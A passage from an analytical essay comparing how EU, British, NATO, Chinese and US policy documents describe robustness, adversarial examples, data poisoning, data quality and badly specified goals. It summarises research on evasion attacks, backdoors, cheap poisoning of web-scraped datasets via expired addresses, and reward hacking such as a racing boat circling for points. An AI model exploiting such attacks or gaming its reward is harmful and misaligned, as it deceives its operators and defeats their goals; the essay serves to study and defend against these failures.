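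The work on robustness thus restarted two days after the first high-risk rules were originally due to take effect, but legislators had already postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date for uses that the Act lists, such as law enforcement and road traffic, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators cited late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The amending law still lists "poor robustness" and "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" as separate risks.

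The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also adds a shortcut for meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system counts as meeting them if it satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. One condition is that the maker demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so a company cannot simply ignore adversarial examples. There is no equivalent shortcut for robustness.

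### Britain: distant machines and new contexts

The British government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 is mainly a ten-year plan for the economy. In its best-known passage on technical risk, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which is a distant and extreme form of specification failure. In the section on data, the government asks whether data are fit for purpose. That is a better test than general accuracy, because pictures of farmland may be fit for one purpose and useless for another.

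Britain's Ministry of Defence came closer to describing the failures of existing systems. In June 2022 it published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and a policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, that contains five ethical principles. The last requires systems to be demonstrably "reliable, robust and secure". The Pentagon had used the same three words, along with "resilient", in 2018 without explaining them.

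The British policy partly explains its principle. A system must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and officials must keep testing those limits, particularly when the system learns or enters a new context. A commander who followed this would test the vehicle detector again before moving it from farmland to desert. Against enemies, the principle relies on cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. These may stop a contractor from altering the training data, but not a soldier from painting a vehicle to fool the detector. The ministry issued more detailed rules on dependable AI in 2024.

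### NATO: the word that the Pentagon removed

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles of responsible use. The principle on reliability is close to the Pentagon's 2020 text. Under it, applications will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and their "safety, security, and robustness" will be tested within those use cases. The allies restored the word "robustness", which the Pentagon had replaced with "effectiveness", and so restored a reason to test applications under changed conditions.

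They also kept the restriction to defined uses, which has the same weakness as in the Pentagon's text.

A separate passage warns that states and other actors will probably try to exploit "defects or limitations" in allied AI, and calls for protection from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". These terms are not limited to computer networks, so they cover a painted roof as well as a poisoned data set. The phrase about defects sensibly links attacks to natural weaknesses, since the enemy exploits a defect that is already there. The principle on governability, like the Pentagon's, calls for a way to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour.

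NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept its six principles. The revision responds to generative AI, which produces text and images, and calls for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Much of what it adds about adversaries concerns their use of AI, for instance to spread disinformation. This is a different problem from attacks on the alliance's models, though officials may call both "adversarial AI".

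### China: one word for safety and security

Chinese uses one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Road safety is *jiaotong anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Writers can add a word to clarify the meaning, as in *wangluo anquan*, "network security", but often they do not. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a change of priorities, but a Chinese translator could use *anquan* for both names.

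English has separate words for safety and security, but researchers don't always distinguish between them. *Safety and Robustness*, a chapter in a handbook by European AI researchers, associates safety with threats without malicious intent and security with intentional threats, but notes that work on adversarial attacks and data poisoning has blurred the distinction.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. It calls for AI development that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and for the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025. The translation by Graham Webster and colleagues for the think tank New America renders the first *anquan* as "safe" and the second as "security". Both are reasonable, but a reader of the English could think that the drafters had distinguished accidents from attacks here.

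The plan contains little about particular failures. It calls for better cybersecurity in AI products and for standard test data. Its research programme is more informative, because one aim is machine learning with strong "generalisation", the ability to do well on data that a model has not seen. This includes coping with distribution shift, though researchers also use the word for success on new data that is similar to the training data.

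A Chinese national committee on cybersecurity standards published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024, with an official English version. The translators used the same two Chinese characters for "safety" in the document's title and for the "security" in "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The word "safety" in the title therefore does not show that the committee was thinking mainly of accidents, and the framework's list of risks shows that it meant both safety and security.

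The list is more specific than any of the American strategies. Under robustness, one sentence gives both "complex and changing operational environments" and malicious interference as possible causes of reduced performance. A separate entry describes adversarial examples, so a reader can still distinguish deliberate attacks from changes in the environment. Another entry covers the theft and alteration of models, including inversion attacks and backdoors.

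The entries on data distinguish between hostile and innocent causes. Attackers may poison training data by tampering with it or injecting errors. Incomplete instructions and unqualified staff may lead to bad labels, which reduce a model's ability to generalise. The tired workers who marked haystacks as vehicles fit this description. The framework also counts illegal or harmful content as a defect in training data, so an accurate text could still be bad data. Engineers usually define quality more narrowly.

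It has no entry for a badly chosen objective. The closest is a warning, listed among the ethical risks of using AI, that future AI might escape human control. The committee issued a second version in September 2025 that keeps the main technical risks and includes preventing loss of control among its principles. Both versions are guidance rather than law.

The table gives the closest wording in the passages discussed here. A dash means that those passages contain nothing specific.

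| Document | Natural shift | Evasion | Poisoning | Data quality | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert guidelines, 2019 | "unexpected situations and environments", under attacks | Attacks in general | "data pollution" | – | – |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the environment | "adversarial examples or model evasion" | "data poisoning"; "model poisoning" | Relevant, representative, suited to the place of use | No term; performance means achieving the "intended purpose" |
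| British national strategy, 2021 | – | – | – | Fit for purpose | "non-aligned" general AI |
| British defence strategy and policy, 2022 | New tests in new contexts | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | – | – |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | Tests of "robustness" within defined uses | "manipulation" | "manipulation, or sabotage" | – | Unintended behaviour |
| NATO revision, 2024 | Same principle | – | – | – | Same principle |
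| Chinese plan, 2017 | Strong generalisation | Cybersecurity of products | Cybersecurity of products | Standard test data | "controllable" |
| Chinese framework, 2024 | "complex and changing operational environments" | Adversarial examples | Tampering and injected errors | Bad labels; illegal content | Future loss of control |
| Chinese framework, 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Loss of control, now among the principles |

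### What automated comparisons can find

More than 60 countries have announced AI policies, too many for most researchers to read closely. For a 2023 report published by the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students had a computer compare the national plans of 54 countries, as part of a set of 213 documents. They used a topic model, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each document d as a mixture of topics k, and each topic as a list of words w with probabilities:

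p(w in d) = Σ p(w in k) × p(k in d), summed over all topics

The researchers choose the number of topics, and the program finds the probabilities that best fit the documents. Singh, Shehu and their students repeated the analysis with several settings to check that the results were stable. They found topics such as transport, education, data ethics and regulation. They also found groups of countries with similar plans, including a European Union group and one led by Britain. American and Chinese policies covered basic research in the most depth, while EU policies covered data governance and ethics in the most depth.

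Topic-model results help show what governments emphasise and which documents to read together. They cannot show what "robust" means in a given sentence, because a standard topic model counts words and ignores their order. It would treat "robust to weather but not to attackers" and "robust to attackers but not to weather" as identical, although they are promises about different failures.

Topic modelling also gives little weight to small changes in wording that matter. It would represent NATO's and the Pentagon's principles on reliability as almost identical, although only one of them requires tests of robustness. Software that lines up similar passages and marks the differences, as plagiarism detectors do, would find that change.

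Translation adds an error that no statistical check on the model can detect. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". If a team analyses Chinese documents in English, China's policy will look more concerned with attacks when the translator prefers "security".

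## Did the documents confuse attacks with accidents and poor data?

Chinese drafters had one everyday word for both safety and security. American and European drafters had separate words for accidents and attacks but still grouped the two in places, usually under "robust". "Poisoned" is also ambiguous, because people use it for data that an enemy has sabotaged and, more loosely, for data that are simply bad. This loose wording matters because the failures have different causes and remedies.

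### Why a good average says little about an attacker

The hypothetical vehicle detector misses 4% of trucks on summer farmland. If the misses are random, an enemy who sends 1,000 trucks gets about 40 past the detector and can't choose which. If every truck has the painted pattern on its roof, about 920 get past. The 4% figure doesn't reflect this because the engineers' test tiles included no painted trucks.

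An enemy can also exploit the 4% without painting anything. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this the "test set attack": the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Suppose that an enemy needs only one truck to get through and sends 50, each with an independent 4% chance of escaping notice. The chance that at least one escapes is

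1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

Real errors tend to cluster, which can help the enemy further. If the training tiles contained hardly any white trucks, an enemy who noticed that the model missed them could send only white ones. This gap in the data would then help the enemy as much as a painted roof, although nobody had tampered with the data or disguised a truck.

### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google, were mainly criticising other researchers' threat models. Well over fifty papers had studied defences under nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many cited security as the reason for the work. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack under those rules, and sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

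| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise worn past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
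| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

A painted truck best fits the row on payloads, since the truck still has to drive and carry its load. If an analyst also looks at the drone photographs, the truck must look ordinary too. The enemy doesn't have to keep the change too small to see in either case.

The best-known example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, so designers have to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone removes them on purpose.

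They also tested the best defence then known for a model that reads handwritten digits. It had withstood many attacks that were limited to small changes to the image. When they altered the background and left the digit legible, the model failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries. Resistance to small changes was a poor guide to how the model would perform against an attacker who was not limited to them.

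One of the five, Ian Goodfellow, used a section of the same paper to dispute his co-authors' argument that a classifier that makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. He replied that the number of mistakes rarely matters for security, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A simple method of altering pictures causes errors in most undefended models, although the altered pictures make up a tiny share of all possible pictures.

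Goodfellow also wanted designers to weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. An army in peacetime can hardly estimate how often it will face such attackers.

The two views are compatible on the point that matters for official wording, which is that a high error rate helps an attacker, as the test set attack shows, but a low one offers little protection. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial data set in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million.

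### How attacks are related to ordinary errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explained how a model that rarely fails by chance can still fail easily under attack. It compared the errors caused by adding random noise, which looks like grain in a photograph, with the errors an attacker could find.

The mathematics is simplest for a linear model, which separates two categories with a flat boundary. Let σ be the strength of the noise in each colour value and μ the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. The distance d from the clean picture to the nearest error is then

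d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so d is about 0.23. A small colour photograph has 3,072 colour values, and noise of this strength typically moves it a distance of

0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54

The noise moves the picture 24 times as far as the attacker needs to, yet it causes an error only once in 100 tries. This is because the picture can move in 3,072 directions, so a random step runs almost entirely parallel to the model's decision boundary, while the attacker moves the picture directly towards it. The defect that causes errors in noise is therefore enough to make the adversarial example possible.

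Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula also holds for neural networks, which have curved boundaries, using several networks and two standard collections of photographs. The nearest errors they found were at roughly the distances the formula predicts. Training against attacks also reduced errors on noisy pictures, and training on noisy pictures gave some protection against attacks. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did not reduce errors on noisy pictures, so a simple test with random noise could have exposed them earlier.

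This is a good reason to study attacks and natural errors together, but a tester still can't check one and assume the other. By the same formula, doubling the attacker's distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require cutting the error rate in noise from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. The engineers' 10,000 held-out tiles are far too few even to measure such a rate.

The link between resisting attacks and coping with natural conditions is also weaker for some conditions than for noise. Training against attacks made the networks worse in fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, a network trained this way classified 55% of the pictures correctly, against 85% for an ordinary one. A model for handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks but no better at handling noise. An army that paid for adversarial training to make a detector "robust" in general might get one that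 performs worse in fog.

An accident can be as severe and as hard to see as an attack. Ford and colleagues found that one of their networks classified 57% of very noisy pictures correctly, but only 10% when they used copies that someone had saved in a compressed format. A person could barely tell the two sets apart.

### What attackers do in practice

Most of the available evidence comes from companies, and it suggests that real attackers use simple methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had used a gradient, which shows the small changes to an input that would most increase a model's error. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*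 (2026) still relies on their work, and treats simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the practical threat to software that watches networks for intruders.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all six of the most studied attacks were possible in some real settings, but that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. Outsiders usually either could query a model and see its answers or had no access to it. Researchers who study poisoning also tend to assume that the attacker can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data.

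Published lists of "real-world" attacks also need to be read with care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines such cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, ordinary precautions outside machine learning would have removed most of the risk.

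*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. The 28 organisations in Microsoft's 2020 survey ranked the same two attacks highest.

This does not prove that computed attacks are rare. Musser and colleagues note that many security teams lack the skills to detect an attack on a model and that organisations seldom share what they find. Participants in their workshop expected attacks wherever criminals could make money or states could gain a strategic advantage. An army that shoots down an enemy's drone may also recover the model inside it, giving the army the full access that attackers of commercial systems usually lack.

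The civilian evidence does support broader wording in one respect. Crude attacks often look like accidents. For example, mud on a vehicle's roof may have splashed up from a bad road, or a soldier may have put it there deliberately. A requirement that covers only mathematically optimised patterns would not cover the soldier's mud.

### Attempts to catalogue the flaws

The 2016 White House plan called attacks on machine learning "cyber attacks". In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, tested how well that label fits. It warned in a published notice that anyone who can influence the inputs of a model trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model gradually, can force the model to make arbitrary mistakes. The centre knew of no specific practical solution. It notified no vendor because the flaw lay in a method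 that the whole industry uses.

Three of the four people who wrote the notice, along with another colleague, then considered what would happen if such flaws received numbers in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue through which companies and governments track known software flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that these numbers matter in practice because, when rules tell US civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean those with a CVE number.

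They found that the flaw in gradient descent would receive the maximum severity score of 10.0, because scores are based on a reasonable worst case and the method could be used to steer a car. The entry would stay open indefinitely, since no one owns the method or knows how to repair it. The flaw still qualified for a number under the catalogue's rules, but several of the centre's analysts thought it belonged in a list of general weaknesses instead.

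Assigning a vulnerability number to a particular trained model worked somewhat better. Spring and colleagues gave the example of two publicly available detectors that fail to detect a person wearing a T-shirt with a certain pattern. An owner of such a detector can at least act on the warning, for instance by switching to infrared cameras or enforcing a dress code.

Their discussion also shows how hard it is to separate attacks from accidents in a formal definition. The centre defines a vulnerability as a condition that allows someone or something to violate a security policy, and it lists "environmental changes" among the possible causes. Spring and colleagues suggest that a classifier's policy might be a maximum error rate. Under that policy, desert terrain and winter light would count as security problems along with an enemy's paint, because each would push the vehicle detector's errors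 above any sensible maximum.

Specialists have since disagreed about whether the existing procedures for software flaws can handle flaws in AI. Most participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe thought the procedures could cover many AI flaws if staff had more training. Several also thought that these flaws resemble algorithmic bias more than ordinary software flaws. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that the existing catalogues are suited to fixed faults in code, and it calls for a separate global database for AI. In January 2025 a working group reported to the CVE Program (2025) that a survey on when to assign CVE numbers to AI flaws had produced "surprisingly mixed results".

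The people who run and use the CVE catalogue have tended to assign numbers to flaws in the software around a model. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the working group drafted a guide for companies and stressed that most problems arise in applications of models. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that poisoned training data and adversarial prompts don't meet the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July about the many ordinary software bugs that AI tools now find. The label "cyber attack" has also fitted trained models poorly in practice.

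### Whether it was wrong to put attacks and accidents together

A document that funds research could reasonably use one word for both attacks and natural errors, and Ford and colleagues give a technical reason for doing so. The Pentagon left "robust" undefined in 2018, but for the purpose of funding research the word was merely broad.

The same breadth is wrong in a testing rule, because a supplier could report an average score without testing the worst case. The European expert guidelines of 2019 made a definite mistake by placing unfamiliar environments under resilience to attack. JASON made a milder mistake in 2017 by leaving the attacker out of its account of adversarial examples.

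Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has the best wording for testing because it deals with errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. The two require different tests even when they share a cause, as the evidence suggests they often do. NATO is also right to warn that enemies may exploit "defects or limitations" in allied AI. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar argument three years earlier.

### "Bad examples, adversary"

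The confusion between poisoned and poor data is clearest in *AI and Intelligent Systems*, a US Army briefing dated 23 August 2018 (Sadler and Pham, 2018). The briefing listed three assumptions that people make when they train models on very large collections of data, including that the data "isn't poisoned (bad examples, adversary)".

The comma allows two readings. If it means "from an", the phrase is correct shorthand for data poisoning. If it means "or an", then haystacks that tired workers labelled as vehicles also count as poison. The other assumptions were that the collection is large enough, and broad enough for general use. An accompanying remark that public data sets are "too pristine" concerns data quality and has nothing to do with an enemy.

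The slide is weak evidence that the Army confused the two. It follows the "End" slide in a presentation marked as a draft, so the speakers may never have shown it. An earlier slide lists "classification errors" and "adversarial input" as separate items. The 2016 White House plan used an equally loose word, "contaminating", but included it in a list of attacks, which made the meaning clear.

### Tampering and drift in the 2025 guidance

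*AI Data Security*, a finished document from May 2025, contains a plainer case. The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance with two other American agencies and with cybersecurity centres in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers the supply of data, "maliciously modified" data and data drift, a common name for distribution shift that develops during use.

The section on maliciously modified data lists five risks, but only two necessarily involve malice. The other three are missing descriptions of the data, statistical bias and duplicate records, which the agencies call "unintended". The agencies acknowledge at the start of the section that innocent errors carry risks too, so they knew the difference and chose a heading that hides it. They also describe attackers who add adversarial examples to training sets, which confuses evasion with poisoning, much as the 2023 White House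 plan did.

The agencies' account of drift is better. They call drift natural and expected, and say it is "crucial" to tell it apart from poisoning. Their rule of thumb is that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack, though exceptions are easy to find.

| | Gradual change | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Crops and light change through the autumn | The army moves its drones to a desert |
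| Hostile | An enemy drives empty trucks past the drones every day for a month | A contractor flips a tenth of the labels before retraining |

One of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, happens overnight. A backdoor fits nowhere in the table because it hardly changes the detector's ordinary scores, so the rule of thumb can help only against cruder kinds of poisoning.

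NSA and its partners give specific advice where they deal with deliberate tampering alone. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, some of which have expired. An attacker can buy the expired addresses and replace the pictures they lead to. Gaining enough control to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection of this kind. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so a vandal can time edits to be copied before anyone corrects them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

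### What an audit of 500 images would find

A hypothetical audit shows why poor data and poisoned data need different checks. An army has one million images. Tired workers have mislabelled 30,000 of them (3%) at random, and a hostile contractor has planted another 1,000 (0.1%). An auditor inspects 500 images chosen at random.

The expected number of ordinary label errors in the sample is

500 × 0.03 = 15

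and the chance that the sample contains none is about one in four million. The auditor will almost certainly learn that the labels are poor, and can estimate how poor. The expected number of poisoned images is only half an image, and the chance that the sample contains none at all is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one planted image. If the contractor had planted only 100, a sample of 500 would miss them all 95% of the time.

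An auditor may also sample a poisoned image without recognising it. In the earlier example of a backdoor, the contractor labelled vehicles that had an orange square on the roof as "no vehicle". An auditor who finds one of these among 15 ordinary mistakes will probably record it as a sixteenth. Some attackers leave the label correct and edit the image too subtly for a reviewer to notice, which the agencies concede is harder to defend against.

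The 1,000 planted images can still do more damage than the 30,000 images with careless mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas the detector learns the same false rule from all the planted images. In a footnote on bias, the agencies quote a similar contrast between random error, which "balances out on the average", and systematic distortion. Some participants in the workshop compared weaknesses in AI to bias, perhaps because in both cases a small but consistent pattern in the data can matter more than a large amount of noise.

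### Cleaning, provenance and access control

Cleaning means correcting labels, removing duplicates and filtering out odd records. Provenance is a record of where each item came from and who changed it. Access control limits who can change the collection, and people often combine it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agencies recommend all of these, and each serves a different purpose, as the invented cases in the table show.

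| Problem | Cleaning | Provenance records | Access control and hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired workers label haystacks as vehicles | Finds and corrects many of the errors | Show which team did the labelling | No help: the workers had permission |
| The collection has hardly any white trucks | No help: nothing in it is wrong | May show that all the images came from one region | No help |
| A hostile contractor adds orange squares | May miss them | Let the army remove the contractor's whole batch, once it suspects someone | No help: the contractor had permission |
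| An outsider alters stored images | May miss subtle changes | A secure log shows an unexplained change | Blocks the outsider or reveals the change |
| Someone buys an expired web address | May miss the new picture | Show the address but not that it changed hands | A hash made when the list was compiled exposes the swap |

Some checks work regardless of motive, so they apply to both attacks and accidents. A hash check detects a changed file whether a faulty disk damaged it or a spy altered it. Provenance records can lead an auditor to a careless team or a hostile one, and data cleaning removes crude sabotage along with honest mistakes. The agencies have a fair reason to cover tampering and accidents in one document, because the same checks apply to both and an engineer who finds a wrong label seldom knows who put it there.

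But cleaning can also make data quality worse. The agencies advise developers to remove statistical outliers before training to defend against poisoning. In a dataset with very few white trucks, those trucks are outliers, and a filter that deletes them may leave the detector unable to detect the vehicles an observant enemy would send. The agencies also ask for representative data and attention to rare cases, but they don't warn that the filter can conflict with these aims.

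On data, the Army's slide was only ambiguous, and the White House's "contaminating" was correct in context. The EU's AI Act and China's 2024 framework rightly separated unintentional defects from tampering. The 2025 guidance rightly treated tampering and drift together, but it wrongly put duplicates and bias under the heading of malice. An office that follows its headings might give those problems to a security team instead of the people who collect and label the images, who can fix them.

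## What happened to badly specified goals?

If engineers reward a vehicle detector for every report, it can produce 310 reports from a valley that holds 40 vehicles and still be doing what they specified. This kind of specification failure is hard to describe in official language, because stock phrases such as "performs as intended" are based on the assumption that the intention was written down correctly.

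### Two readings of "as intended"

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a CSET primer for policymakers, distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designers want, the design specification is the objective they build into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does. In the primer's example, designers want a robot to move a mug quickly without breaking it or anything else. They might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. That objective would not penalise the robot for setting the mug down hard enough to crack it.

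A contract that requires a system to "perform as intended" could therefore require it to meet either the design specification or the ideal specification. The over-reporting detector meets only the first. Nobody can look up the ideal specification to prove the failure, because anything officials write down becomes another design specification. A longer document can narrow the gap between the two, but somebody still has to notice what is missing.

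Apart from the invented detector, the cases in the table come from Rudner and Toner. The last involves no machine at all.

| Case | What people wanted | What they rewarded or required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vehicle detector | An accurate count | Number of detections | 310 reports for 40 vehicles |
| Amazon's tool for rating résumés | High ratings for strong candidates | Resemblance to people Amazon had hired | Lower ratings for résumés with words such as "women's" |
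| Social media recommendations | Active users, without radicalising any | Time spent and clicks | Extremist content for some users, it appears |
| Compulsory staff training | Better understanding of a subject | Attendance once a year | Staff sat through it and mostly ignored it |

### A boat that never finished the race

The best-known documented case dates from December 2016, two months after the first White House research plan. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The program used reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting itself to earn more reward.

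Players of CoastRunners are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The program it trained found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way.

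Suppose a customer had ordered this program with the requirement "scores at least as well as human players". The boat would have passed verification with a score 20% above the requirement, but failed validation once the customer watched a race. Repeating the benchmark would not have revealed the problem, because it measured the same score that the program had learned to maximise. A useful test needs a measure that was not used in training, such as whether the boat crossed the finish line.

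Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trace the boat's behaviour to "reward shaping", the practice of giving a program small rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each reward then equals the change in some quantity Φ that depends only on the boat's position s. Over a journey of T steps the rewards add up to

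[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Everything between the start and the end cancels out, so if Φ is the distance along the course, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns nothing. The targets in the game instead gave points on every lap. If each of the three targets were worth 10 points, 34 laps would earn 1,020 points, more than a 1,000-point prize for finishing.

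The goal in a racing game is easy to repair because a race has an obvious measure of progress. There is no such obvious measure of a good reconnaissance report. OpenAI suggested letting a program learn from human demonstrations or ratings, or from many similar games, but admitted that these methods could go wrong too. A program might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty, then apply that lesson somewhere more dangerous.

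Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of such behaviour by 2020, and they expected the problem to grow as algorithms improved. A strong algorithm finds the lagoon, whereas a weak one might never discover it and would go clumsily round the course, which is closer to what its designers wanted. An army that gave its detector a better learning algorithm without changing the reward could therefore get more false reports.

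### Specification, robustness and assurance

DeepMind researchers had already found an exact way to distinguish bad goals from other failures. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) built small simulated worlds, each with two scores. The program receives the reward R but never receives the second score, here called R*, which measures what the designers want.

- If R = R*, the program has the right goal, and any failure to reach it is a robustness problem.
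- If R ≠ R*, the program has the wrong goal, which is a specification problem.

Under this rule, distribution shift and adversarial attacks both count as robustness problems, but the over-reporting detector does not. A document that used "robust" for both changes in weather and attacks would follow the DeepMind scheme, but it would still need another word for bad goals. The method also requires someone to write down R*. This is feasible in a toy world, but an army can compare the detector only with its officers' judgement.

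In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a leading research conference, credits them with the division. It defines specification as setting out the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling the system. The organisers listed fairness under specification, next to reward hacking.

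CSET brought the three categories to policy readers in 2021 with an overview that opened its series of primers. It defined assurance as the ability of people operating a system to easily analyse and understand it. That is narrower than the engineers' meaning, since an operator may understand why the detector over-reports but have no evidence that it will stop. The overview gave officials in Washington a third sense of "assurance", after the two that the National Security Commission on AI had already used in its final report that year.

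### The idea in official documents

The White House named "goal misspecification" as a current difficulty in 2016 and again in 2019. The 2016 edition of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* also described the problem, without naming it, in its chapter on ethics, which noted that ethical principles are often vague and "hard to translate into precise system and algorithm design". The next edition, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), added that human designers' goals should define "safe AI objectives". That addition was sound, but the same page blurred the difference between verification and validation.

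The Pentagon's 2018 strategy promised only "less unexpected behavior", but unexpected behavior can be a success as well as a failure. In their DeepMind article, Krakovna and colleagues gave a real example of each. In the failure, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In the success, the program AlphaGo astonished Go experts with Move 37 in its match against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the difference to whether the specification was right, but wrote that they had no objective way to tell such cases apart.

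The commission's appendix contains the fullest official account. Besides reward hacking, Horvitz and colleagues list a separate failure, "inadequate specification of values", and compare its results to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the fable of a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. They also explain how values get into a system as numbers. A self-driving car's objective might be

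U = w₁ × speed + w₂ × safety

Raising w₁ makes the car faster and less safe, so "someone or some organization" has to choose the weights. Horvitz and colleagues wanted agencies to record these choices with their reasons, and to set limits based on "disallowed outcomes". A limit on false reports would have stopped the detector. (Their passage on thresholds contains a slip: it warns that finding more true cases often means more false negatives, when it should say false positives.)

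Part of the problem was also described as bias. Horvitz and colleagues cite Amazon's résumé tool to warn the Pentagon, which wants machine learning to help assess its personnel, about fairness. Rudner and Toner cite the same tool as a case of misspecification. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different fixes. An office that treats the problem as bias may collect more résumés from women, which would do little good if the tool still rewarded resemblance to past hires.

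A footnote in the appendix describes a similar case, comparing a Pentagon program for spotting service members who may become unfit to deploy with a civilian program that chose patients for extra care to reduce costs. The civilian program disadvantaged Black patients. Cutting costs and helping the sickest people are different goals, so the civilian program's failure was also at least partly one of specification.

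The EU's AI Act, the most detailed of the binding texts, has no term for badly specified goals. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act assumes, without saying so, that some metric accurately measures each requirement and that adapting a system to satisfy the metric will not make it worse overall. OpenAI's racing boat is a counterexample to the first assumption, because the metric OpenAI used for racing measured something else. Roth and colleagues also expect that a company whose product meets the official standards will be much harder to sue. If so, a manufacturer has a legal reason to follow a metric that its own engineers think is poor.

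Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, binds Pentagon officials. The 2018 strategy summarised one passage from it, and the commission quoted its rule on human judgement. Neither the passage nor the rule mentions a badly chosen objective.

### Advice from outside government

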